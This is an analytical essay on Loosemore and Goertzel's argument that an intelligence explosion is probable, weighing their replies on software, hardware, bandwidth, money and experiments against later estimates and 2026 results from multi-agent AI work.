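# "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable": Loosemore and Goertzel's argument and its critics

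## What does the essay claim, and what does it leave open?

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) is an essay by two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design more intelligent AI systems, which do the same in turn. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that this process will very probably follow once an AI can do AI research as well as a capable human researcher. Most of the essay is about possible bottlenecks, where the slowest necessary input limits the speed of the whole process. They think none of the usual candidates would stop an intelligence explosion.

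### Good's argument and Sandberg's question

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity ever needs to make.

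Good made that conclusion conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Loosemore and Goertzel quote the passage at the head of their essay but stop just before this condition. The omission doesn't weaken their argument, because they ask whether an explosion would happen and leave aside whether anyone could control it. But readers who know Good only from this quotation will think he was more optimistic than he was. In the same pages, he estimated the machine's value at a colossal sum but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning it could be negative, and allowed that the human race might become redundant.

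The two arguments also start from different levels of machine intelligence. Good's explosion begins with a machine far more intelligent than any human, while Loosemore and Goertzel's begins with an AI on a level with good human researchers. They credit Good with the view that a human-level machine would soon give way to a much more intelligent one. Good did believe something similar, but for a separate reason that he stated very briefly. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no reason for the factor of two. The 2011 essay therefore has to argue for the step from human level to well above it, which Good covered in one sentence.

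An email prompted the essay. On 19 January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg wrote to the Extropy mailing list, a discussion list for people interested in the far future of technology, under the title *Limiting factors of intelligence explosion speeds*. Sandberg had come from a workshop on intelligence explosions, where the confidence of the participants was striking because they were confident of different things. Some expected self-improvement to run far ahead of society's ability to adapt, so that the first system would take everything. Others expected it to go slowly enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. Sandberg asked the list which factor most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and offered seven candidates:

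1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interaction with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the hardware that AI demands, set against the hardware available
6. bandwidth, the rate at which data can move within or between systems
7. lightspeed lags, the delays that arise because no signal travels faster than light

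The list addressed a question about speed, but Loosemore and Goertzel treated it as the sceptics' case that no explosion would happen, and answered that case. The difference matters because a factor that can't stop a process could still determine whether it takes two years or fifty.

### The authors and the versions

Loosemore and Goertzel both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Loosemore was at Wells College in Aurora, New York. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran his AGI work through a company, Novamente LLC, and is a leading developer of OpenCog, a software framework for AGI. They acknowledge their stake in the subject, calling their own opinion "clearly biased" when they predict that AGI research will eventually receive funding.

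*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* first appeared on 7 March 2011 in H+ Magazine, an online magazine about future technology and human enhancement. A user shared it on the discussion site LessWrong as *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted it on 22 March with only Loosemore's name in the byline. A revised text became chapter 5 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The volume carries a 2012 copyright, although the e-book and hardcover came out in April 2013. The chapter credits Loosemore and Goertzel, in that order, and is followed by a short commentary by the futurist Peter Bishop.

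Loosemore and Goertzel toned down parts of the essay for the book. In 2011 they promised "a clear refutation" of the case against an explosion, which became "a clear counterargument" in the book. They also cut a closing remark that the creation of a suitable AGI is itself highly probable, along with the whole objection about quantum computing. But they kept the conclusion's boldest claim almost unchanged, that the likelihood of a transition from a suitable AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

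### What the thesis says

The essay claims that if a self-understanding, human-level AGI exists, then AI systems with something like 100 to 1,000 times human general intelligence will very probably follow. Loosemore and Goertzel set aside whether and when anyone can build the first AGI, apart from mentioning a survey at a 2009 AGI conference in which a majority of an "admittedly biased" sample thought it achievable by the middle of the century. In the abstract of *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011), Goertzel suggests some sort of technological singularity around 2040 to 2060 if current trends continue, but the joint essay's argument does not depend on that forecast.

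Loosemore and Goertzel say an intelligence explosion has one absolute prerequisite, which is that the AGI can understand its own design. It must also be able to think "analytically and imaginatively" about improving the design of intelligent systems. An AGI that could only run a household would not qualify. If all AGIs were like that, there would be "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit progress. Others call the more capable kind of system a "seed AGI", but Loosemore and Goertzel prefer "self-understanding, human-level AGI". They count the explosion as beginning when a sufficiently qualified one starts work at an AGI research laboratory.

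That starting point excludes the decades in which human researchers develop and train the first such AGI. It also excludes the much longer growth of intelligence in human history, although Loosemore and Goertzel grant that one could reasonably call that an explosion too. The thesis is easier to defend as a result, because any obstacle that would keep the first AGI from existing falls outside the argument. Loosemore and Goertzel use this exclusion explicitly when they discuss software complexity.

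Loosemore and Goertzel use a loose scale on which 1H is human-level general intelligence, and the explosion they have in mind runs from 1H to 100H or 1,000H. They do not deny that it could go further, but they think present concepts are inadequate for prediction beyond that point.

It is less clear what the H measures. Loosemore and Goertzel say that no measure of general intelligence is at once precise, objective and extensible beyond the human range, and that a common-sense understanding will do. In the book they also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that the case for an explosion needs no exact definition of general intelligence, only some quantity that goes along with practical ability and that greater ability can raise further. That is reasonable for a qualitative essay, but they describe the goal in at least three ways. Sometimes it is a rate of discovery 100 or 1,000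 times the human rate, and sometimes a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches. In the conclusion, the "operative definition" is a rise of two or three orders of magnitude in the speed of thought, and "perhaps" in its depth as well.

Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish speed of thought, which means running the same thinking faster, from depth of thought, which means thinking with better mechanisms. They expect depth to be harder to improve, and possibly subject to limits that nobody yet understands, but they regard faster hardware, which the computer industry has long delivered, as mundane and reliable. They argue that either route yields greater intelligence, since even human-level creativity achieves more at a thousand times the speed.

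A machine could then fit one of the three descriptions without fitting the others. A mouse that thought a thousand times faster would still never learn algebra. Similarly, a human-level AGI running a thousand times faster would meet the operative definition but might never be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Whether it would make discoveries a thousand times faster than humans depends on how much of discovery is thinking. Good was more cautious about raw speed. He expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so many things at once. Loosemore and Goertzel do not need to address this difficulty, because they start with a machine that already performs at 1H and ask what happens when it runs faster.

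Loosemore and Goertzel write that in a 1,000H world an AGI scientist could go from high-school physics to relativity in a single day, assuming that the whole factor of 1,000 is speed. A day at that rate holds 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. The example favours their argument because Einstein reached relativity largely by thinking about results that others had already obtained. They also say that a 1,000H system might bring a thousand years of science and technology in one year, with the necessary proviso that physical experiments do not become a significant constraint within that range.

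### Who would build it, and how fast it would go

Loosemore and Goertzel expect the intelligence explosion to begin publicly. They doubt what they call the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, in which a lone inventor secretly builds the first AGI in a shed. They argue that technological progress increasingly depends on rapid communication between many parties, so one person is unlikely to outpace teams working on similar projects. A team would struggle to keep such a long and difficult project secret. They also don't expect the finished invention to be neglected, as the telephone and the phonograph were for a time while people failed to see their uses. These points support their later claim that investors will rush to fund the technology, since investors would first have to know about it.

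Loosemore and Goertzel commit to very little about speed. The first AGI might take two months to double its intelligence, or five years. The shorter time fits an AGI that runs open-source software on ordinary hardware and needs only more machines and a modest number of software changes to double its intelligence. The longer time fits one that needs an expensive and unusual supercomputer whose owners move slowly. They say the difference would matter greatly to governments, companies and individuals, who would have little time to adapt in the fast case, but they consider it fairly minor to the underlying process.

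They do not follow the two figures through to 1,000H, though the sum is short. A thousand-fold rise takes about ten doublings, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If every doubling takes as long as the first, the climb lasts about 20 months in the fast case and about 50 years in the slow one. For 100H, which takes between six and seven doublings, the figures are about 13 months and 33 years. A constant doubling time is only one possibility, however, and the total is very sensitive to it:

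| First doubling | Every doubling takes the same time | Each takes half the time of the one before | Each takes 50% longer than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 4 months | 19 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 10 years | about 570 years |

Loosemore and Goertzel expect positive feedback, in which better AGIs speed up the making of still better ones, and this favours the shorter times. They also say that depth of thought may have unknown limits, which favours the longer ones. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

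Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long climb to 1,000H as an explosion "of sorts", because it would be something new for humans to create intelligences that create greater ones. At a steady pace, that climb means one doubling every ten years, or growth of about 7% a year. This seems inconsistent with the abstract of the book version, which describes the "relatively rapid" creation of ever more intelligent systems and the "rapid emergence" of dramatically superhuman ones. Forethought's more recent *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* avoids the difficulty by using two terms. "Recursive self-improvement" covers any chain of AI systems that helps to produce better ones, including chains whose gains soon fizzle out, and "explosion" is reserved for the dramatic cases.

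The generous time limit also helps to explain why the essay is both confident and cautious. Loosemore and Goertzel warn of an "irreducible uncertainty" before they address the objections. They say that so many factors interact that even the smallest and least expected could limit the rate of progress or trigger the explosion, and that we should be wary of conclusions that seem too firm. A few pages later, they treat the explosion itself as beyond serious doubt. The two statements are compatible if the uncertainty concerns the pace and the confidence concerns the eventual outcome. But then the thesis is weaker than the word "explosion" suggests. On that reading there is no deadline, so a bottleneck that only slows progress is no evidence against the thesis, and only something that permanently halted progress below 100H would disprove it.

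### The seven objections

Loosemore and Goertzel argue from general considerations and leave out their own ideas about how to build an AGI, which they think would be more controversial. They merge the first two of the seven items on Sandberg's list, and in the 2011 version they bring the total back to seven by adding the objection that human-level intelligence may need quantum computing. The book has only the other six. They rely on faster hardware in their replies on software, bandwidth and lightspeed. In those on experiments and lightspeed, they argue that two independent limits are unlikely to take effect at exactly the same point.

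| Objection | Reply in one line |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working AGI would attract so much public and private money that the earlier growth rate would cease to matter. |
| Slow experiments | Today the shortage of able scientists holds research back more than nature does, and greater intelligence would find faster experiments. |
| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
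| Hardware requirements | A need for supercomputers would damp only the early stages, because falling costs would later allow many more copies. |
| Bandwidth | Research divides into separate tasks, and a single AGI could run far faster before its internal bandwidth became a limit. |
| Lightspeed lags | Neurons signal so slowly that electronics could give a thousand-fold speedup before these delays mattered. |
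| Quantum computing (2011 only) | No evidence shows that the brain depends on it, and if intelligence did require it, the explosion would come a little later. |

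## Do software complexity and hardware limits stand in the way?

Loosemore and Goertzel's replies on software, bandwidth and lightspeed delays all fall back on the claim that an AGI unable to improve its own design can still run that design a thousand times faster. Their reply on hardware requirements depends instead on the ability to copy a trained AGI.

### One fallback for three objections

The software objection is that even an AGI that understands its own code might find the code too complex to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel doubt this, partly because an AGI might connect directly to programming tools, including formal verification systems, which check whether code or a proof is correct. But they don't insist on the point, because "we can always fall back to arguments based on clock speed", the number of basic steps a processor takes each second.

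Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish bandwidth between AGIs from bandwidth within one. They see little risk of a bottleneck between AGIs, which could divide research into separate tasks and would rarely sit idle waiting for a free channel. They worry more about bandwidth within an AGI. If its working memory needs a link between every pair of items, n items need n(n−1)/2 links, so ten times as many items need about a hundred times as many links. They accept that this could limit depth of thought, but argue that speed could rise by several orders of magnitude first, because a brain-like AGI with parts as slow as neurons would exchange packets of information only about once a millisecond. They answer the lightspeed objection with the same comparison, and call a thousand-fold gain from silicon and copper "a conservative estimate".

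Even if the fallback works, it is doubtful that speed alone amounts to self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term "recursive" for a system that gets better at getting better. Buying more memory would not qualify, but engineering a faster type of memory would. He expects better hardware mainly to speed a system up, and thinks the deeper gains need new algorithms. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* called clock speed "the killer argument" but still had doubts, because the AGI would have to raise its clock speed using only the intelligence it already had, as human engineers do, "and we don't call that an explosion". Loosemore and Goertzel could answer that a faster AGI would finish the next round of engineering sooner, though that holds only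 for the part of engineering that consists of thinking.

### Can an AGI run a thousand times faster?

When Loosemore and Goertzel wrote, chipmakers had already lost their usual way of making processors faster. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the end of exponential growth in single-processor performance and concludes that parallel computing must take over. Slides presenting the Council's findings date the stall to 2004. A year after the essay, the National Academies' *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) reported that power and heat kept higher clock rates from improving performance any further.

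Loosemore and Goertzel do not consider heat, which limits clock speeds. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller, so a chip of a given area gave off about the same heat however many transistors it held. But transistors need a minimum voltage to switch reliably, and once engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, raising clock speeds made chips hotter.

The comparison with neurons is also misleading. An ordinary processor takes a few billion steps a second and a neuron fires at most about a thousand times, so ordinary chips are already more than a million times faster. If the first human-level AGI runs on such chips and still thinks at human speed, it has used up that advantage, perhaps by doing in sequence much of what a brain does in parallel. Any further thousand-fold speedup would have to come mostly from more parallel hardware. Under Amdahl's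 law, if a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, extra processors can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 1/s. A thousand-fold gain therefore requires that less than 0.1% of the AGI's thinking be sequential.

Today's models give a rough idea of actual speeds. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 copies of a model from the AI company Anthropic worked for 28.7 hours and wrote about 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Each copy therefore averaged about 19 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for tools. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 850 words a minute, or five or six times the speed of ordinary speech. This is far below 1,000 times, though words per minute is a crude measure of thought, especially when much of the output is code.

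AI models are getting faster, but in modest steps. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the previous version, and customers can pay double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster again. It would take about 26 successive gains of 30% to reach a factor of 1,000. Loosemore and Goertzel treat the fallback as the easy option, but it is a hard, though not impossible, engineering problem.

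### How far a signal can travel

The lightspeed reply holds up better because simple arithmetic supports it. If the essay's one-millisecond exchange were sped up 1,000 times, it would take a microsecond. A signal in a cable moves at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres a second, so it would cover about 200 metres in that time, or 100 metres each way if the sender has to wait for an answer. A machine the size of a large building could therefore run a brain-like design at 1,000 times neural speed. At a million times, each exchange would take a nanosecond and the signal would cover only 20 centimetres, or 10 each way, so the whole machine would have to be about as small as a brain.

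Loosemore and Goertzel also reach the same conclusion through probability. They say that for lightspeed to block the speedup, it would have to impose its limit at "exactly the same level" as the biology of neurons, which they consider an implausible coincidence. This overstates how closely the limits would have to match, since lightspeed would block a thousand-fold gain if its limit lay anywhere below 1,000 times the speed of the brain. The calculation does rule this out, because it puts the limit for a brain-sized machine near a million times the brain's speed.

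The reply would fail for machines that meet the limit sooner, such as one spread over several data centres or one whose parts exchange data far more often than neurons do. Even a compact machine would be close to the limit at a million times neural speed, but Loosemore and Goertzel make no claims about gains that large.

### Software first, factories last

Loosemore and Goertzel describe a move to faster hardware as "most probably the quickest route to an intelligence increase". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the opposite order. It separates three feedback loops:

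- **Software:** AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to make AI.
- **Chip technology:** AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that the same number of factories can make better chips.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

Forethought expects the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it from their own operations. Chip research involves physical experiments and specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice outside the AI companies. Chip production also needs advanced robots. The delays increase in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes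 years.

An AGI that gave up on improving its software and turned to hardware would therefore be choosing a slower loop. But Forethought's analysis supports the essay's claim that difficult software need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates roughly even odds that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress. The odds rise to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% for all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

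The test for acceleration is whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either slowdown or acceleration. In the simplest model, research effort grows in proportion to the AI's capability, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the number of output doublings per doubling of total research. The table applies this formula to the ten doublings that lead to 1,000H, starting from the essay's fast case of two months and assuming that intelligence rises in step with software.

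| Output doublings per doubling of research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 3,000 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | about 5 months |

At the low end of the estimated range, software complexity would effectively stop an intelligence explosion unless hardware made up for it. Loosemore and Goertzel have no such estimate, so they can't tell how often hardware would need to do so.

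Overall, physical limits leave a lot of room for AI to improve. In a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) measure this room in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it. They estimate that software could contribute about 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They assume that training a future model would take 10^29 calculations, five orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^24 in a human lifetime of learning. They then add eight more, the midpoint of their range of 4 to 12 for possible improvements on the brain.

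Their hardware estimate starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, or 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule at ten erasures per calculation. Chips at the time they wrote performed about 10^13 calculations per joule, which leaves room for about six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement. However, they report room for only about a 200-fold improvement within the current type of chip technology. Building more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, could add about five orders of magnitude.

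A factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, well within these totals. But a 200-fold increase falls short of that, and an AGI that relied on better chips alone would need a new kind of chip. The estimates are also for total computing, not the speed of a single train of thought. Extra computing helps most when the AGI can use it to run many copies of itself.

### One expert becomes many

Copying is central to Loosemore and Goertzel's reply on hardware. Human experts take decades to train, and nobody can duplicate them. Once an AGI had mastered a field, its owners could copy it to create "an instant community of collaborating experts". This would be harder if each copy needed a world-class supercomputer. Loosemore and Goertzel think a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. In that case, the explosion would start slowly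 and speed up as hardware became cheaper, helped by the AGIs' own work on better machines.

Sandberg had written about the same problem three months before the email that prompted the essay. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), based on a talk with the researcher Carl Shulman, he linked the number of copies of the first AGI that could be run to the date it arrives. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will arrive as soon as researchers can afford the machine it needs. They will have little computing power left for copies, and growth will at first go no faster than hardware improves. If software limits AI, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When the first system arrives, there will be a "hardware overhang", with enough spare computing power to run many copies at once, and the explosion could be sudden.

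The two accounts agree that expensive hardware would slow the start of the explosion but not prevent it. Sandberg was less confident that extra researchers help in proportion to their number. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because some experiments and insights have to wait for earlier ones. Adding copies would run into the same limit.

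So far, running many copies of an AI model has proved practical. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a version that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model completed the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Martin and colleagues explain that one researcher directed dozens of agents, which are copies of the model that act on their own. In a later run, 1,000 copies reproduced the result about nine times faster, with no researcher directing them. That run used a newer model, a list of intermediate steps and 47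 results from the first attempt, so only part of the speedup came from having more copies.

At Anthropic's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the 2 billion tokens from the second run would cost about $80,000, or $80 per copy, excluding input charges. None of the copies needed its own supercomputer. Loosemore and Goertzel were also right to expect AI to work directly with formal verification tools.

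Loosemore and Goertzel were less right about how easily the copies would work together. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. A platform with a shared map of which statements still needed proof solved the problem. When the team tried running 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The worry about bandwidth between AGIs was misplaced, but coordination took work. The task was also unusually suitable, since people can divide a known proof into pieces and a computer can check each one. Research with no known answer is harder to divide.

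Loosemore and Goertzel also address the hardware objection that intelligence might require quantum computing. They say there is no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects in ways that matter to intelligence, and that such effects would be unlikely to survive in something so large and wet. Even if the brain did use them, a machine might solve the same problems differently. And if intelligence did require quantum computers, engineers would need some time to develop them. This last reply is hardly necessary, because the essay assumes that a human-level AGI already exists. Whatever kind of computer it requires must therefore exist too, and the remaining question is how quickly people could build more of them. The mathematical work of 2026 ran on ordinary digital computers, which further weakens the objection.

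### Does chip design get too hard?

The LessWrong user who shared the essay in *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* raised a more technical objection to the fallback, pointing out that designing hardware involves NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in the class. Examples include graph colouring, which comes up in memory optimisation, and the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points, which comes up in circuit design. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all cases of such problems exactly (written as P ≠ NP). If they are right, the user argued, each improvement in hardware may help less with designing the next.

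If an exact solution takes 2^n steps for n items, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. The user had become less worried about this limit after earlier discussions, but still thought that Loosemore and Goertzel could not answer the objection about software complexity just by pointing to better hardware.

Yampolskiy suggests that self-improvement is probably NP-complete, because other researchers have proved that some simple problems of deciding how to divide thinking time are NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, he argues, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and improving those solutions will take more hardware rather than more intelligence. But he also thinks we are probably very far from the ultimate limits, so a self-improving system could look superintelligent to us before reaching them.

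Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the broader claim that computational complexity makes powerful AI impossible. Complexity theory mostly describes the time needed to solve the worst cases exactly, which engineers rarely need to do. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Two machines subject to the same complexity limits can also differ enormously in speed, and an AI can use more computers or make more copies of itself.

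Branwen also disputes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% of the AI's own level. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself with almost no effort, which would produce a mind at 100% of its level. This refutes the claim that each generation must be less intelligent than the last, but it doesn't show that each will be much more intelligent.

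Branwen accepts that returns diminish, so a weaker form of the LessWrong objection still holds. The rate at which they diminish matters more, and the history of chips is encouraging. Engineers have always faced these NP-complete problems, yet according to Forethought, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a smaller gain from thinking alone, and even smaller gains as chips approach physical limits.

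In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions of complexity theory. The hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a certain kind of logical formula, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm beats that bound, with an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, though they may still be true.

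The refutation does very little for chip design. It brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, one of the LessWrong user's two examples, and P versus NP is still open. It also doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

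The result matters more for the original objection about software. An AI found an algorithm that many experts had thought impossible. This is some evidence that AI systems can make progress on software by inventing new methods, without relying on faster machines.

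## Would money or slow experiments hold the process back?

Better software and faster chips both cost money and depend on experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel answer the worry about money with a prediction that has largely come true. Their answer about slow experiments is weaker, and that worry matters more now because AI experiments compete for limited computing power.

### The money arrived early

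Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a working AGI would attract so much investment that the growth rate of the economy would stop mattering. They say even Japan, whose economy was stagnant when they wrote, would pay to develop a powerful AGI once someone had demonstrated one. Governments would fear that a rival might get there first and would spare no effort, as in Project Apollo in the 1960s. An AGI would also earn money immediately in software, finance, and military and intelligence work, and some of that money would pay for further research.

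All this assumes that the AGI already exists. In 2011 AGI research had very little funding, and conceivably investors would never believe in it and nobody would build a prototype. Loosemore and Goertzel thought such a "permanent winter" was too unstable to last. They expected an investment boom like the one that built up the internet in the late 1990s.

The AI investment boom has arrived, and it is larger than the internet boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, already more than the telecom boom of the 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that spending will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification or highways took. Investors committed this money before anyone had an AGI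 as the essay defines it.

Loosemore and Goertzel were less right about the cost. They expected progress in neighbouring fields to keep reducing the investment needed to reach the start of an explosion, but the leading companies have spent more and more. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion.

Computing is now a major expense for AI companies. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure a year earlier, but compute costs took 58% of it, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The company made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on the high price of compute bought on short-term contracts. Anthropic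 has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

This makes it doubtful that economic growth has become irrelevant. Five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the figure for 2026 at more than $800 billion. For the first time, that exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so they rely increasingly on outside lenders and investors. Another eightfold rise would take the American buildout from 2.5% of GDP to about 20%. It is hard to see where that much money would come from unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

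Furman estimates that the AI buildout has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, mostly because the country imports about three quarters of what the extra spending buys. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only a small effect on productivity. These findings don't refute the essay's reply, since a self-understanding AGI could be worth far more than today's systems. But until one exists, the AI boom depends on investors' expectations, and the internet boom that Loosemore and Goertzel chose as their precedent ended in a crash.

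### Are scientists scarcer than experiments?

Money can't always make an experiment go faster. An AGI that wanted to move to better hardware would need a laboratory, and might have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments may take a fixed time however much intelligence anyone applies to them. Others may only look slow, because a cleverer experimenter could get the same information from "micro-experiments" or from nanotechnology. Nobody can tell in advance how many are of each kind, so they offer an argument that doesn't depend on the answer:

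1. Research today is short of able scientists. Companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, and they don't complain that nature is too slow.
2. If experiments were also as fast as they could be, two separate limits would have taken effect at the same moment, which would be an implausible coincidence.
3. Experiments can therefore probably go faster. If the number of scientists in the world doubled, some of them would find out how.
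4. AGIs would supply the missing intelligence, so the real limits on experiments lie "further up the road, out of sight".

Loosemore and Goertzel confuse physical limits on the speed of experiments with practical ones. They give a good reason to think that experiments are slower than physics allows, but a laboratory can be far from any physical limit and still spend most of its time waiting for results.

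A laboratory that spends its budget well can be short of scientists and experiments at once. If another million dollars would produce more discoveries when spent on scientists than on equipment, a sensible director would move money from equipment to scientists until an extra dollar did equally well on either. From then on, both hold the laboratory back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that if a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, each input matters in proportion to its share of spending. When salaries take 60% of the budget and equipment takes 40%, 1% more scientists raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more equipment raises it by about 0.4%. High salaries for scientists therefore show that scientists are valuable, but not that experiments are plentiful.

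The third step still holds despite this criticism, since more scientists would surely find some faster methods. But it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold speedup. If each doubling of the number of scientists made experiments 10% faster, the step would be true, but a thousand times as many scientists would make experiments only about 2.6 times as fast.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* objected that thinking faster might help an AGI get through the existing literature but would not "come up with new data", which takes feedback from the real world and a lot of luck. The commenter added that before an AGI could use micro-experiments and nanotechnology, it would have to invent them with the same slow methods everyone else has.

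Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) develops a similar idea into a formal argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion in 2014. Benthall treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and asks how a system could improve its own predictions. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware, but it could not sensibly revise its starting assumptions without evidence. Further improvement would require more hardware or better data, both of which have to come from outside the system.

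Benthall admits that the argument is not decisive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could still contribute about 13 orders of magnitude, which suggests that today's systems are not yet close enough to a ceiling for it to matter. Data may also be less of a constraint than Benthall thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. Benthall's emphasis on hardware has held up better.

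### When experiments run on chips

Most experiments in AI research consist of training or testing a model, which takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. An AI company with a million AI researchers might therefore have most of them waiting for chips to test their ideas. This compute bottleneck is the modern form of the objection about slow experiments.

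How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on how easily thinking can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can largely make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute soon contributes little.

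A standard formula shows how much this matters. If compute K and research labour L have equal weight, then

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

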